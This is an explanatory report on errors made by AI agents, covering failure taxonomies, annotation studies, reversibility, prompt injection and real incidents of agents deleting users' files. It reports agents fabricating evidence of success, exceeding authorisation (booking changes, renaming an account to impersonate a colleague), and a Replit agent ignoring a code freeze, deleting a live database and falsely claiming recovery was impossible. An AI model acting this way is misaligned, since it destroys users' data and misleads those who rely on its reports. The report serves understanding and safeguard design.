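# Errors made by AI agents on real tasks, and safeguards for their users

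## What is an AI agent, and what counts as an error?

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task over many steps by operating software on a person's behalf. Unlike a chatbot, which replies with text, an agent can edit files, send messages, book travel or move money. Programmers had agents first. *Inference After Coding Agents* (Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich, 2026) dates the earliest coding agents to around 2023 and their widespread use to early 2025. It cites a survey from early 2026 in which 20% of quantitative social scientists reported using one regularly.

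Even capable agents make mistakes, and users often cannot predict which attempts will go wrong. Developers therefore add safeguards, which are features that prevent, catch, limit or reverse an agent's errors, such as a request for approval, a spending cap or an undo button. Whether a safeguard works depends on what the agent does and what counts as an error.

### How an agent works

A language model by itself only produces text. It predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one), draws a token at random from that prediction, adds it to the input and repeats. To act, the model needs a harness, which is the software that assembles its input, runs tools and applies the permissions the user has granted. The model asks for an operation by writing a tool call, a request in a fixed format that names a tool and the details to use. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, says in its developers'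 guide *How tool use works* that the model never runs anything on its own. The harness carries out the operation, adds the result to the model's input and queries the model again, repeating this until the model replies without a tool call.

In a hypothetical example of the loop, Ruth asks an assistant to pay this month's electricity bill. The assistant has tools to search her email, open attachments, list the payees saved at her bank, and make payments.

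1. The harness assembles the input: standing instructions, descriptions of the four tools, and Ruth's request.
2. The model requests an email search for "electricity bill". The harness runs the search and returns two messages from Northfield Energy, one from November and one from December.
3. The model requests the November attachment. The harness returns a bill for $84.
4. The date on that bill does not fit the request, and the model now asks for the December attachment. The harness returns a bill for $96.
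5. The model requests the list of payees. It contains Northfield Energy twice, with account numbers ending in 4471 and 8052. The first belongs to the flat that Ruth left in April.
6. The model requests a payment of $96 to the account ending in 4471. The harness passes the request to the bank, which returns a confirmation number.
7. The model writes to Ruth that it has paid her December electricity bill, and quotes the confirmation number. The message contains no tool call, so the loop ends.

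A trajectory is the full record of an attempt, with every step, tool call and result. Ruth reads only the last line of hers. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) explains that each turn in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, also ends with a message to the user, but that a single turn can contain hundreds of tool calls and its main output is often the set of changes on the user's machine.

Two properties of the model make agents less predictable than ordinary software. The model draws its tokens at random, so the same request can produce a different trajectory tomorrow, perhaps one that picks the right account. The model also keeps no memory from one conversation to the next, as Gunsilius and colleagues note. If Ruth corrects the account number today, the agent will not have the correction in January unless the harness has stored a note and puts it back into the input.

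### Errors and failures

Ruth's assistant made one error when it opened the November bill and another when it chose the account ending in 4471. An error is a wrong step, and a failure is an attempt whose outcome does not meet the task's requirements. *Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses the words this way. Engineers of dependable computer systems use "error" for the wrong state that a bad step leaves behind, but they also distinguish it from the failure that may follow.

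The requirements include limits on how the agent may reach the goal. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, describe a task as a goal, conditions that must stay true throughout, a set of authorised actions, and a budget. Suppose Ruth's current account had been $40 short and the assistant had topped it up from her savings, without being asked, before paying the correct account. The electricity company would have been paid, but the attempt would still be a failure because Ruth never authorised the transfer. This is an overeager action, one that serves the task but goes beyond what the user allowed. Stopping before the task is finished, however, can be acceptable. If the assistant had found two Northfield accounts and asked Ruth which one to use, the bill might have gone unpaid for an hour, but Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*,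 would count such a referral to a human as reliable behaviour.

Many errors don't lead to failure. The mistake with the November bill only added one step to the assistant's work. Zhao and colleagues examined 1,794 attempts at command-line tasks by seven models, and found that the models had recovered from at least one error in 71% of the successful attempts. *When to Intervene?* (Duan, Jia and colleagues, 2026) counted 1,403 errors in web and desktop tasks. The agents corrected 725 of them without help, typically within two or three steps. The models in both studies date from 2025 and early 2026, so the exact shares will have changed since.

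Correcting only some errors seems to help little. Agents in Duan's sample completed 60.0% of tasks when they recovered from every error, 18.0% when they recovered from some, and 20.6% when they recovered from none. Easy tasks may make agents more likely both to correct their errors and to finish, so the gap does not prove that the corrections caused the successes. But a single uncorrected error can be enough to make a task fail, as one would expect if later steps build on earlier ones.

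The wrong account number shows how an error spreads. It went into the payment request, the bank sent a genuine confirmation of that payment, and the closing message reported success. Each step after the choice of account was right, given what came before. *Failure as a Process* describes a similar real case. A coding agent ran a command to enter a project folder. The command failed without printing anything, and the agent carried on as if it had worked, building an entire website in the wrong place. The error occurred at step 2, but the first visible sign of it came at step 23. Across the failed attempts in that study, the error that decided the outcome came at a median of step 7, and the first visible sign came about ten steps later.

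*Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) uses the term "silent failures" for attempts that fail even though their last step looks correct, as Ruth's did. The study also separates out failures in which annotators could find no single decisive mistake, so a user looking for one wrong step will sometimes not find it.

### Wrong answers and wrong actions

If Ruth had asked a chatbot which account to pay and it had wrongly named the one ending in 4471, she could have compared the answer with the number printed on the bill and ignored it. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) describes a chatbot's failures as informational and an agent's as operational, because the agent's effects persist after the conversation ends. This contrast is slightly too sharp, since people act on wrong answers too. Pan and colleagues cite the legal case over Air Canada's chatbot, which gave out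 inaccurate information about bereavement fares. But a person who receives a wrong answer has a chance to doubt it before acting, and an agent with a payment tool removes that chance.

The distinction also applies to an agent's own tool calls. Some only read, such as searching, opening and listing, while others change something. *Trajectory-Level Speculation with Semantic Verification for Tool-Using Agents* (2026) builds a system on this difference. A wrong read changes nothing outside the agent's history and can be removed from it, but editing the history doesn't undo a change to a record. This is why opening the November bill was harmless. A wrong read does harm only through later actions based on it.

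Wang and colleagues describe an agent that crossed this line without any apparent need. The agent was working in a simulated software company and had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner where some code was stored. It opened the user administration page, renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to a different colleague, and waited 81 turns for a reply. Restarting the agent from an earlier point would have erased its false belief that Alex had received the question, but the account would have kept its new name.

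### Severity and reversibility

A pass rate, the share of tasks an agent completes, counts every failure equally, even though some failures harm users much more than others. Suppose two assistants each handle 1,000 payments. The first fails 50 times, always by saying that it could not pay, and each failure costs the user about $2 worth of time. The second fails five times, but each time it sends $1,200 of rent to a stranger who keeps it. The second assistant fails a tenth as often but costs its users sixty times as much, an average of $6 per payment compared with 10 cents.

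Pan and colleagues put this reasoning into a formula:

risk ≈ P(violation) × E[severity | violation]

Risk is the probability that something goes wrong, multiplied by how bad it is on average when it does. The severity of agent failures tends to be heavy-tailed: most are benign and a few are catastrophic. The average can therefore look tolerable even when one possible loss is more than a household could absorb, so it is worth considering the worst plausible outcome separately.

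Reversibility is whether someone can undo the effects of an action, and how much money or effort that would take. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sorts agents' actions into five classes. The right-hand column applies them to Ruth's assistant.

| Class | What recovery takes | Example from the illustration |
|---|---|---|
| No effect | Nothing; the action changed nothing outside the agent | It opens the November bill |
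| Restorable | The user can put back a recorded earlier state, and no outsider has seen the change | It files the bill in the wrong folder on Ruth's computer |
| Compensable | A known further step reaches an acceptable equivalent, at a known and limited cost | It overpays by $12, and the supplier credits the next bill |
| Hard to recover | Another person, an outside process or open-ended effort | It pays the old account, and Ruth must persuade the supplier to move the money |
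| Irreversible | Nothing will do it | It emails Ruth's bank statement to a stranger |

Sorting real tools this way takes judgment. Sufi reviewed 148 of the pair's draft labels with an AI's help, and kept 75, moved 67 to a less reversible class and moved six to a more reversible one.

An error's severity doesn't depend only on whether it can be reversed. A typo in a thank-you note can't be undone once the note is sent, but it is trivial. A refund a week later can compensate for a mistaken payment, but the error can still do real harm if the rent falls due in the meantime. *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (2026), which grades the consequences of agents' actions, adds two properties: whether the effect reaches other people, and whether the action gives someone lasting access. On that scale, setting up a standing payment to the wrong account is worse than making one wrong payment.

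Delay can make an error harder to reverse. If Ruth's bank lets her cancel a payment within an hour, a mistake she notices right away takes one phone call to fix. But the assistant told her all was well, so she won't learn of this mistake until January, when she gets a reminder with a late fee.

### Accidents and attacks

Nobody wanted Ruth's money to go to the wrong account. But suppose the December message had contained a line in tiny print telling AI assistants to send all payments to another account, and the assistant had complied. This would be prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in material the agent reads, and those instructions redirect it from the user's task to the attacker's. Agents are exposed to it because, as Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Securing Computer-Use Agents*, a single input stream can mix the user's wishes, harmless page content,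 retrieved documents and text under an attacker's control.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published in March 2026, lists four reasons why an agent might take a dangerous action. Two are accidents, in which the agent is overeager or misjudges what an action will affect. The third is prompt injection. The fourth is a misaligned model pursuing its own goal, which Anthropic said at the time it was not seeing in practice.

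A safeguard that blocks payments to unknown accounts works whether the cause is an accident or an attack. An error rate measured on ordinary tasks is informative about accidents, which arise from the same sort of tasks. It is less informative about attacks, because an attacker looks for the one message that works and can send it repeatedly. This report mainly covers accidents, and includes attacks where they change the verdict on a safeguard.

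### Security and confidence

Safeguards have two aims, security and confidence. Security means that the safeguard prevents harmful actions or limits the harm they do. Confidence means that the user relies on the agent as far as its record warrants, so feeling safe is not enough. Blanket suspicion is also a mistake. For example, a user who rechecks every step of an agent with an excellent record on small bills has misjudged the agent and lost most of the benefit of delegating.

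Wang and colleagues define dependability as delivering "service that can justifiably be trusted". The confidence aim is based on the word "justifiably", and one part of it, calibration, can be measured. Calibration is the agreement between stated confidence and actual success. If a well-calibrated assistant reports 95% certainty on each of 100 payments, about 95 of them should be correct.

Ruth's case shows that a safeguard can serve one of the two aims without the other. Suppose her bank refuses any payment above $150 that comes from the assistant, without telling her. The cap provides security because no single mistaken payment can cost her more than $150, but it doesn't show her how often the assistant picks the wrong account. After a year without a large loss, she may credit the assistant rather than the cap, and connect it to a business account that has no cap.

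Or suppose that she receives a monthly statement, checked against her suppliers' records, showing that three of the assistant's last 100 payments went to the wrong account. She now knows how far to trust it, so she might leave the water bill to the assistant and pay the rent herself, which reduces how much she could lose. But the statement won't stop the next wrong payment from going out.

A safeguard can also miss both aims while appearing to meet them. Before step 6, the harness asks Ruth to approve a payment of $96 to Northfield Energy. The amount and company are right, and she presses yes. Only the account number is wrong, and the screen doesn't show it. Her money goes to the old flat's account as before, but she now believes she has checked the payment. Showing the number would have given her a chance to catch the mistake, if she was still reading such requests closely. People read them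 less closely as they answer more of them, which Anthropic calls approval fatigue.

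## What kinds of mistakes do agents make, and how are they identified?

Researchers usually identify agents' mistakes by reading the trajectories (step-by-step records) of failed attempts. An annotator, who may be a person or another language model, finds the step where the attempt went wrong and labels it, for example as a "false premise" or "incorrect verification". A taxonomy is a set of these labels with their definitions. Developers can use a label to see what to repair, and users can use it to see what to check, provided that another annotator would have chosen the same label.

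### Finding the step that went wrong

Annotators look for the mistake that caused a visible problem, such as the choice of account that led to Ruth's late fee. *Root-Cause Attribution Is a Search Problem* (2026) uses a language model as its annotator and instructs it to find the first failure and treat the final error as a symptom. The model must also separate faults outside the agent, such as a broken tool or an incorrect grader, from the agent's own mistakes, even if the agent handled those faults clumsily.

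Song, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Aegis*, read trajectories from start to finish. They divided each task into subtasks. For example, they split a request to move tomorrow's flight to the cheapest option into four: fetch the customer's profile, fetch the bookings, find the cheapest flight and change the booking. Annotators then marked the first subtask that failed, ignoring slips the agent corrected itself, such as a mistyped command. In Ruth's trajectory, they would ignore the November bill and mark the choice of account.

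Li, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *CodeTracer*, worked backwards through the failed attempts in a collection of 3,326 coding trajectories. They started with the test that the agent's finished work failed, found the step that produced the error, and looked for the earlier decision that led to that step. They repeated this until the preceding steps contained no error or the cause had nothing to do with the agent's decisions. The annotators could check ambiguous cases using the task's specification, a reference solution and the software environment.

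Annotators in both studies knew that the attempt had failed, and hindsight can make a reasonable choice look like a mistake. Knowing that an attempt succeeded can have the opposite effect. *Fix How It Acts, Not How It Thinks* (2026) uses Claude Opus 5.5 as the annotator and withholds the outcome of successful attempts, so that the model can't judge an attempt free of errors just because it succeeded. For failed attempts, the researchers tell the model which tests did not pass, but they also had it judge twenty of these attempts again without that information.

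Researchers can test a diagnosis more rigorously by removing the supposed cause and running the task again. Song and colleagues did this with medical records, where a tool returned only part of a patient's history by default. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 failed 11 of 30 tasks, and in ten of them the annotators found that the agent had not collected all the information it needed. The researchers then changed the tools, for example by adding a note of how many records existed and how many the agent had retrieved. All ten failures of that kind disappeared, which confirmed the diagnosis. But the change also exposed a second problem, as four tasks now failed because the agent used up its allowance of turns or tokens.

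### How far annotators agree

The usual measure of agreement between two annotators is Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement expected by chance. For example, annotators A and B might read the same 100 failed attempts and note whether the agent was wrong about a file or record.

| | B: yes | B: no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: yes | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| A: no | 5 | 65 | 70 |
| Total | 25 | 75 | 100 |

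They agree on 85 attempts. But A answers "yes" 30% of the time and B 25% of the time, so even if they answered at random in those proportions, they would both answer "yes" on 7.5% of attempts (0.30 × 0.25) and both "no" on 52.5% (0.70 × 0.75). Chance alone would give 60% agreement. Kappa is the share of the remaining room for agreement that the annotators actually achieved:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.85 − 0.60) / (1 − 0.60) ≈ 0.63

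A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. Correcting for chance matters most for rare labels. If A and B each apply a label to five of 100 attempts and overlap on only one, they agree on 92 attempts, but kappa is about 0.16.

Li and colleagues had a second annotator label a random 15% of their trajectories, and agreement on which step was critical reached a kappa of 0.73. Two people would rarely pick the same step of a long trajectory by chance, so this suggests that the annotators chose different steps in roughly a quarter of cases. Zhao and colleagues, who studied command-line agents, reported kappas from 0.78 to 0.94, depending on the label. Their two annotators started from the same draft by Claude Opus 4.6, which may have made their answers more similar.

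Agreement can also improve because the annotators rewrite the definitions. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) presents the widely used Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST), developed from more than 150 traces, or trajectories, of agents working in teams. When three annotators first tried the labels on five traces, kappa was only 0.24. They split, merged and deleted labels and tried again on new traces, and kappa eventually reached 0.88. In *When Agents Fail* (Islam, Ayon and colleagues, 2026), two students labelled developers' reports of bugs in agent software. They settled their disagreements as they went, and their agreement rose from slight to values of 0.93 and above.

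These final values show that people who have argued over the definitions together can apply them consistently. A newcomer with only the written definitions might do worse. Kappa also measures only consistency, so two annotators who share a misunderstanding will still score well.

### One mistake, two labels

*TRAIL* (2025) is a collection of 148 traces in which annotators marked every error they found, 841 in total or an average of 5.68 per trace. Some of its more than 20 error categories overlap, so one mistake can be counted twice. *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents* (Madvil, Dym and colleagues, 2026) describes a trace in which the model should have used a search tool but answered from its own knowledge with made-up output. The annotators labelled this behaviour both "Goal Deviation", a planning error they rated as high impact, and "Instruction Non-compliance", a reasoning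 error they rated as medium impact.

The location of an error can be just as uncertain. In another example from Madvil and colleagues, an agent called a scrolling tool with the wrong arguments (the details sent with the call) four steps in a row. The annotators blamed the tool's operation in two steps and the model's request in the other two, though the cause was the same each time.

### Models as annotators

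The traces behind MAST averaged over 15,000 lines, so researchers increasingly use models to read them. Models are better at identifying the type of error than at locating it. Madvil and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 whole traces from TRAIL and compared the errors it flagged with those that people had marked. On web research tasks, 29% of its flags were on a marked step, and on longer coding tasks only 7% were. When the researchers had the same model judge each step separately and combined the results with checks on the whole trace, the figures rose to 82% and 86%.

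Labeling errors precisely is also difficult. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) found that models sometimes identified broad categories but struggled to judge whether a later response had repaired an earlier mistake. *ReCast* (2026) used three models from different companies to identify the step that caused each of 1,496 failures. All the valid answers matched in 766 cases, two of three matched in 346, and the remaining 384 went to manual review. Models can agree on a wrong answer, so their vote doesn't replace checking a sample by hand.

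Cost also limits how much of the record is read. *Agents' Last Exam* (2026) used OpenAI's Codex to write a structured analysis of each failed task. Codex had to cite a file as evidence for every claim, but it was not allowed to open the full transcript and worked from a shorter log instead.

### Six kinds of mistake

The taxonomies describe many of the same mistakes under different labels. Agents misread requests, hold wrong beliefs about files or records, misuse tools, plan poorly or lose track of context, fail to verify their work, and take actions beyond what the user authorised. This grouping is this report's own, and some mistakes fit more than one category.

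An agent that misreads a request does something other than what the user asked, or drops a stated requirement. In a file-management task that Song and colleagues annotated, the user asked for a file with specific content, but the agent filled the file with its own interpretation of that content. Someone who checked only that the file existed would have missed the error. Zhao and colleagues attributed 14.9% of failures to agents ignoring or forgetting an explicit requirement.

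Wrong beliefs about the state of files or records were more common in that study. Acting on an unverified assumption accounted for 30.7% of the errors that decided the outcome, the largest share of any cause. In one case, an agent had to set up a shared folder at a particular location. It first tried `sudo`, a program that runs commands with administrator rights, and got the error "sudo: not found", which meant only that the program was missing. The agent concluded that it lacked permission and built the folder somewhere else. It then checked the access settings on this wrong folder and found them all in place.

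Agents often make mistakes because they don't check facts they could look up, or because they act against facts they have already seen. *ACCORD* (Jiang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) examined 30 failures by GPT-5-mini in a simulated set of everyday apps. In 11 of them, the agent acted without gathering the information it needed. For example, an agent told to delete a payment card from several apps deleted it from one and assumed that no other app stored a card. In another 10, the agent acted against information already in its history. Jiang and colleagues suggest that agents overlook facts that appeared many steps earlier or are buried in long replies.

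Wrong tool use covers choosing the wrong tool or calling the right one incorrectly. The scrolling tool in the TRAIL trace took no arguments, but the model supplied an empty name and value, and the call failed with an error message. Mistakes like this waste time but are easy to detect. A well-formed call can also contain the wrong value, as Ruth's payment did, and the tool then carries it out.

As a task grows, agents can fail because they plan poorly or lose context. Song and colleagues describe an agent that correctly collected customer-service handling times but then miscalculated their average. Given only the list of times, the same model consistently got the average right. The researchers blame the other material that had accumulated in its input. Planning can also fail when an agent pursues a side issue. Sebin, Jha and colleagues (2026), in *IBM and UC Berkeley Diagnose Why Enterprise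 Agents Fail*, found that when the Kimi K2 model was investigating outages in computer systems, it often abandoned the investigation after a minor tool error to debug its own scripts.

Missing or false verification includes finishing without checking the work, checking it badly, and reporting a success that did not occur. Madvil and colleagues describe an agent that had to find airflow figures for two items in a YouTube video. Its search assistant reported that it could not find them. The main agent substituted approximate values, which it attributed to community recollections, and answered "1325, 1250". The answer matched the format the user had requested and did not indicate that the numbers were invented.

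Zhao and colleagues found that agents claimed success with fake evidence in 26% of failed attempts. In 84% of these cases, the fabrication began at or after the point from which the agent never recovered, so it usually concealed a failure rather than causing one. Li and colleagues found that on tasks none of their five models could solve, the agents often presented placeholder output as real results instead of reporting failure. A report of success is therefore least reliable on the tasks that are hardest for the agent.

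Overeager action is the hardest of the six to count, because few taxonomies have a label for it. Song and colleagues include a clear example under "domain rule violation", in which airline agents changed bookings against the airline's rules. The customer wanted the change, so the action served the task, but the agent had no authority to make it. The same label covers the opposite mistake, refusing a change that the rules permit. *AgentRx* (2026) likewise puts skipped steps and unnecessary actions in one category.

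*WorldBench* (2026), a test of agents in many languages, comes closer with its category of "collateral edits", changes the task didn't call for. These made up a substantial part of every agent's failures. But an unwanted change doesn't always come from overeagerness. Jiang and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to order the items on a checklist when the shopping cart already contains three other items. An agent that orders the whole cart without looking is mistaken about its contents, while one that sees the extra items and decides the user would probably like them is overeager. The user receives the same parcel either way, but a reminder to check the cart would help only the first agent.

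### What the larger studies found

Cemri and colleagues sorted the failures of agent teams into 14 types. Problems with the specification and design of the system made up 41.8% of the failures, misalignment between agents 36.9%, and faulty verification 21.3%. These figures are now mainly of historical interest because the teams ran on models from the period of GPT-4o and Claude 3. The failures that arose between agents also reveal little about a person working with a single assistant. Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of command-line agents, uses a version of the list with nine types, which drops or merges those that don't apply to a lone agent.

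Sebin and colleagues applied MAST to 310 newer traces, in which a single agent investigated outages. They compared three models:

| Model | Average share of true causes found | Failure modes per failed attempt | Traces with lost conversation history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 75.5% | 2.6 | 0% |
| Kimi K2 | 28.6% | 4.7 | 7% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 12.4% | 5.3 | 24% |

The strongest model made fewer kinds of mistakes per failed attempt. Its main weakness was incorrect verification, which was 52% more common in its failed attempts than in its successful ones. It tended to detect the right signals but finish before confirming them.

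Comparing failed attempts with successful ones is important because some apparent mistakes are harmless. Over 90% of Kimi K2's successful attempts contained repeated steps, which MAST treats as a failure mode. An engineer might also query the same measurement several times to see whether a system is recovering. In a similar comparison, Zhao and colleagues found that agents received visible error signals in 74% of successful attempts and 72% of failed ones, but responded to at least one signal before it was too late in 92% of the successes, compared with 37% of the failures.

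The mix of mistakes also depends on the type of work. Song and colleagues examined 142 failures by three 2025 models, GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and o3, on five types of task. As described above, almost all of GPT-4.1's failures with medical records came from incomplete information. In file management, seven of its 13 failures came from not following the user's instructions. With customer records, five of its six failures came from running out of turns or tokens, partly because it had to copy long lists of cases from one tool call into the next. These breakdowns cover only GPT-4.1 and come from one team of annotators.

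In *TRACE*, Roy Chowdhury, Acikgoz and colleagues studied a broader sample of around 10,000 trajectories from seven models, including GPT-5.4 Mini and Kimi K2.5, on four sets of tasks. They grouped failures by the ability the agent lacked: turning a plan into actions, monitoring progress, or evaluating the outcome. Some patterns of failure recurred across model families and tasks, which suggests that switching to another company's model won't remove them.

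Some mistakes come from the software around the model. In *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI*, Shah, Morovati and colleagues (2026) analysed a sample of 385 from 13,602 problem reports and code fixes in 40 open-source agent projects. They attributed 155 faults to infrastructure, such as incompatible software packages and poor error handling, 86 to reasoning and control, 67 to context and memory, and 62 to tools and outside services. (These published counts add up to 370, 15 fewer than the sample.) In one case, a database tool did not report errors from a deletion, so an agent would not have the information it needed to notice the problem.

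Developers file reports about crashes and installation problems because they can see and reproduce them. Nobody would file one about Ruth's payment, because every component worked as its programmers intended. We therefore can't conclude from these reports that infrastructure causes most of the failures users experience.

In *Beyond the Leaderboard*, Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais (2026) merged more than 60 named categories of mistakes from 27 papers into six clusters: tool calls, planning, long tasks, coordination between agents, safety and security, and faulty measurement. The last cluster covers mistakes by researchers rather than agents, such as letting a test's solution leak to the model. Albayaydh and colleagues acknowledge that another team might have drawn the boundaries differently.

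Many of the numbers in the synthesis are out of date, including GPT-4's 0.6% success rate at planning trips under several constraints. The synthesis also cites an early 2025 finding by the evaluation organisation METR that agents completed fewer than 10% of tasks that take a skilled person over about four hours. By November 2026, METR reported that public models could complete half of tasks lasting up to 27 hours. The synthesis is therefore more useful for learning where agents have had difficulty than for estimating how often they fail now.

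### Why the percentages cannot be pooled

These studies' results can't be averaged to find what share of agents' mistakes are wrong beliefs, because the studies count different things. In Ruth's trajectory, Song's annotators would record one mistake, the choice of account. TRAIL's annotators, who mark every error, might record three: opening the wrong month's bill, choosing the wrong account and reporting success without checking. *WorldBench* assigns a single category based on the final outcome and the recorded execution, and would probably record a wrong output. In a sample of 100 attempts like hers, wrong beliefs would therefore make up 100% of the mistakes by Song's count, 33% by TRAIL's and 0% by *WorldBench*'s.

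| Study | What it counts | Largest group |
|---|---|---|
| Cemri and colleagues | Every occurrence of a failure mode in a trace | Specification and system design, 41.8% |
| Zhao and colleagues | The one error that decided the outcome | Unverified assumptions, 30.7% |
| Song and colleagues | The first subtask that failed | Differs by type of work |
| *WorldBench* | The outcome of each failed attempt | Wrong output, among stronger models |
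| Shah and colleagues | Faults in reports and code fixes | Infrastructure, 155 faults |

Studies may classify the same behaviour differently. MAST places repeating a step under specification and system design, the Terminal-Bench taxonomy places it under execution, and TRAIL places it under planning and coordination. *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026), which has ten failure modes in three groups, places it under control flow. A rise in "planning errors" from one study to the next could therefore be due entirely to differences in classification.

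Researchers can still compare percentages within a study, where the same annotators applied the same labels to several models. They can also check whether a pattern appears under several taxonomies. Zhao's annotators attributed 57.9% of decisive errors to the agent ignoring, forgetting or misreading available information, and 32.8% to a lack of knowledge or skill. Li and colleagues, using a different method, found that agents' exploration was only slightly less useful on unsolved tasks than on solved ones, but the share of steps that correctly changed something fell from 30% to 21%. Both results suggest that agents often find the right information and then fail to use it. However, the two studies used several of the same 2025 models, so they are not fully independent.

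### Which mistakes persist in newer models

Mechanical mistakes have become less common as models have improved. In *WorldBench*, weaker agents produced more malformed actions and reached the step limit more often. Reaching the limit accounted for up to 43% of failures in one of the smallest models. Albayaydh and colleagues report that models have steadily improved at choosing a tool and filling in its details when a task needs only one call. Losing the conversation history was a serious problem for GPT-OSS-120B but did not occur with Gemini 3 Flash.

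Wrong beliefs and poor verification have been more persistent. Zhao and colleagues tested seven models with three harnesses, and misused information caused 44% to 80% of failures in every combination. Gemini 3 Flash, the strongest model in the outage study, failed mainly by accepting its own conclusions too early. The stronger agents in *WorldBench* mostly failed by producing the wrong output, and they still made collateral edits.

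A type of mistake can make up a growing share of failures even as it becomes less frequent. Suppose an older agent fails 40 of 100 tasks and falsely reports success on ten of those 40, while a newer agent fails only ten tasks and falsely reports success on five. False reports have risen from 25% to 50% of failures, but their number has halved. The user may still find it harder to know when to intervene, because a larger share of the remaining failures is hard to notice. A malformed tool call produces an error message and an endless loop produces no result, but an agent that has a wrong belief and does no proper check can hand over work that looks finished.

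## How do ordinary requests end in lost files or money?

Much of the research on agents' mistakes uses test environments, where a wrong deletion destroys only a copy. Users have also described mistakes on their own computers and accounts. Seven of these incidents, from February 2025 to November 2026, began with everyday work such as tidying a desktop, sorting an inbox, correcting page numbers or finding cheap eggs. In four, the agent deleted files that the task gave it no reason to delete. In the other three, it did something the user had forbidden or never requested.

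### Deletions that reached too far

In September 2026, a software developer gave Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, 11 repairs to make to programs that analysed stock-options data. The developer told it to work on copies of the relevant files and leave the originals alone, according to TechRadar's *'I broke something'*. Ten repairs went smoothly. The eleventh was to rebuild a "mirror", a set of copies used for testing. The old mirror contained 614 junctions, which are Windows folders that look ordinary but point to another place on the computer, in this case the developer's working files.

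The project's script could not refresh the mirror in place, so the agent wrote a script to clear it out. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* explains that this new script protected the linked folders but not the folders nested inside them. It deleted 55,550 files in 103 seconds, of which 7,332 belonged to the old mirror and 48,218 were working files.

The developer used Git, a program that stores earlier versions of files, but the script also deleted most of what Git had stored. Git could still list thousands of filenames but could no longer restore their contents. The developer admitted to not having properly used GitHub, an online service for Git projects. TechRadar described the files as unrecoverable, although commenters suggested recovery software and Windows snapshots. The story comes from the developer's Reddit post, which has since disappeared.

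A month earlier, an agent testing a safeguard against wrong deletions had deleted a developer's home directory, the folder that holds a user's personal files. Guillemot recounted in *Bad news* (2026) that his agents kept filling the computer's temporary folder, `/tmp`, with gigabytes of leftovers. He asked Claude Fable to give each agent a temporary space that would be easy to clear. When he complained that the script seemed over-complicated, Fable began an unrequested critical review of its own design. The review triggered Anthropic's safety classifier twice, and the harness switched him first to Opus 5 and then to the older Opus 4.8.

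Opus 4.8 noticed that a link inside `/tmp` could lead a deletion to files elsewhere, the same hazard as the junctions. It wrote a script meant to delete files only inside `/tmp`, and tested it by trying to delete the home directory. Guillemot's posts say only that the script didn't work. Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* reports that the script correctly identified the home directory as a dangerous target, but that the agent then ran a cleanup step that reused the variable name (a label for a stored value) from the test, and so deleted the home directory.

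Guillemot stopped the process too late to save his 700 GB of data, which included a week's work. He had no daily backup, but he recovered most of it from GitHub and from fragments on the disk that OpenAI's Codex pieced together. Tom's Hardware suggests that the switch to a weaker model contributed, because Fable might have noticed the name clash. Nobody has reported running the same test with Fable, so this is conjecture.

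In February 2026, the venture capitalist Nick Davidov asked Anthropic's Claude Cowork agent to organise the desktop on his wife's computer and delete temporary Office files, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1441*. The agent deleted a folder of more than 15,000 family photos spanning 15 years.

In *Blundering Husband Asks Claude AI to "Organize" Wife's PC*, Landymore quotes the agent's explanation that its script had run `rm -rf`, which deletes a folder and everything in it, on "what it thought was a separate empty folder". Listing the folder's contents first would have revealed the photos. NDTV's *I Nearly Had A Heart Attack* notes that the deletion bypassed the computer's Trash because the agent used a typed command. Davidov recovered the photos after Apple's support staff told him about an iCloud feature that restores earlier files.

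William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, also recovered files that an agent had deleted. In November 2026 he asked Claude to update the page numbers in an old set of lecture notes and went to lunch. He returned to a message that the agent had accidentally deleted his current syllabus and a year of notes. NDTV's *Professor Asked Claude For Help. It Deleted His Lecture Notes Instead* reports that he restored everything from Dropbox, an online storage service that keeps earlier versions of files.

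Baude's request didn't involve deleting anything, so a user can't judge a task's risk only by whether it requires something dangerous. But the case reveals little about the cause, because the agent blamed its "own carelessness", which doesn't explain what command it ran or why.

### Actions the user had forbidden or never requested

In July 2025, the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was nine days into building software with Replit's AI agent. He had declared a code freeze and told the agent to make no more changes without explicit permission. The agent still ran a database command that deleted the live records of 1,206 executives and at least 1,196 companies, according to LatestLY's *Replit AI Goes Rogue* (2025), which reproduces his posts.

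The agent then told Lemkin that Replit's rollback feature could not restore the database and that it had destroyed every earlier version. Lemkin tried the rollback anyway, and it worked. A Replit spokesman, quoted in IT Brew's *How reversible is an agentic mistake?*, said that the agent had "hallucinated" the claim and that the company now makes it search Replit's documentation before answering. If Lemkin had believed the agent, he might have lost months of work.

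Lemkin told Fortune (2025) that knowing more about such tools would not have prevented the deletion but would have led him to challenge the agent's statement about it. The Stack called the affair a storm in a teacup and suggested he should have read the manual. This is a fair criticism of how he handled the recovery, but reading the manual would not have stopped the agent from ignoring the freeze. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" and said the company had begun to separate development databases from live ones.

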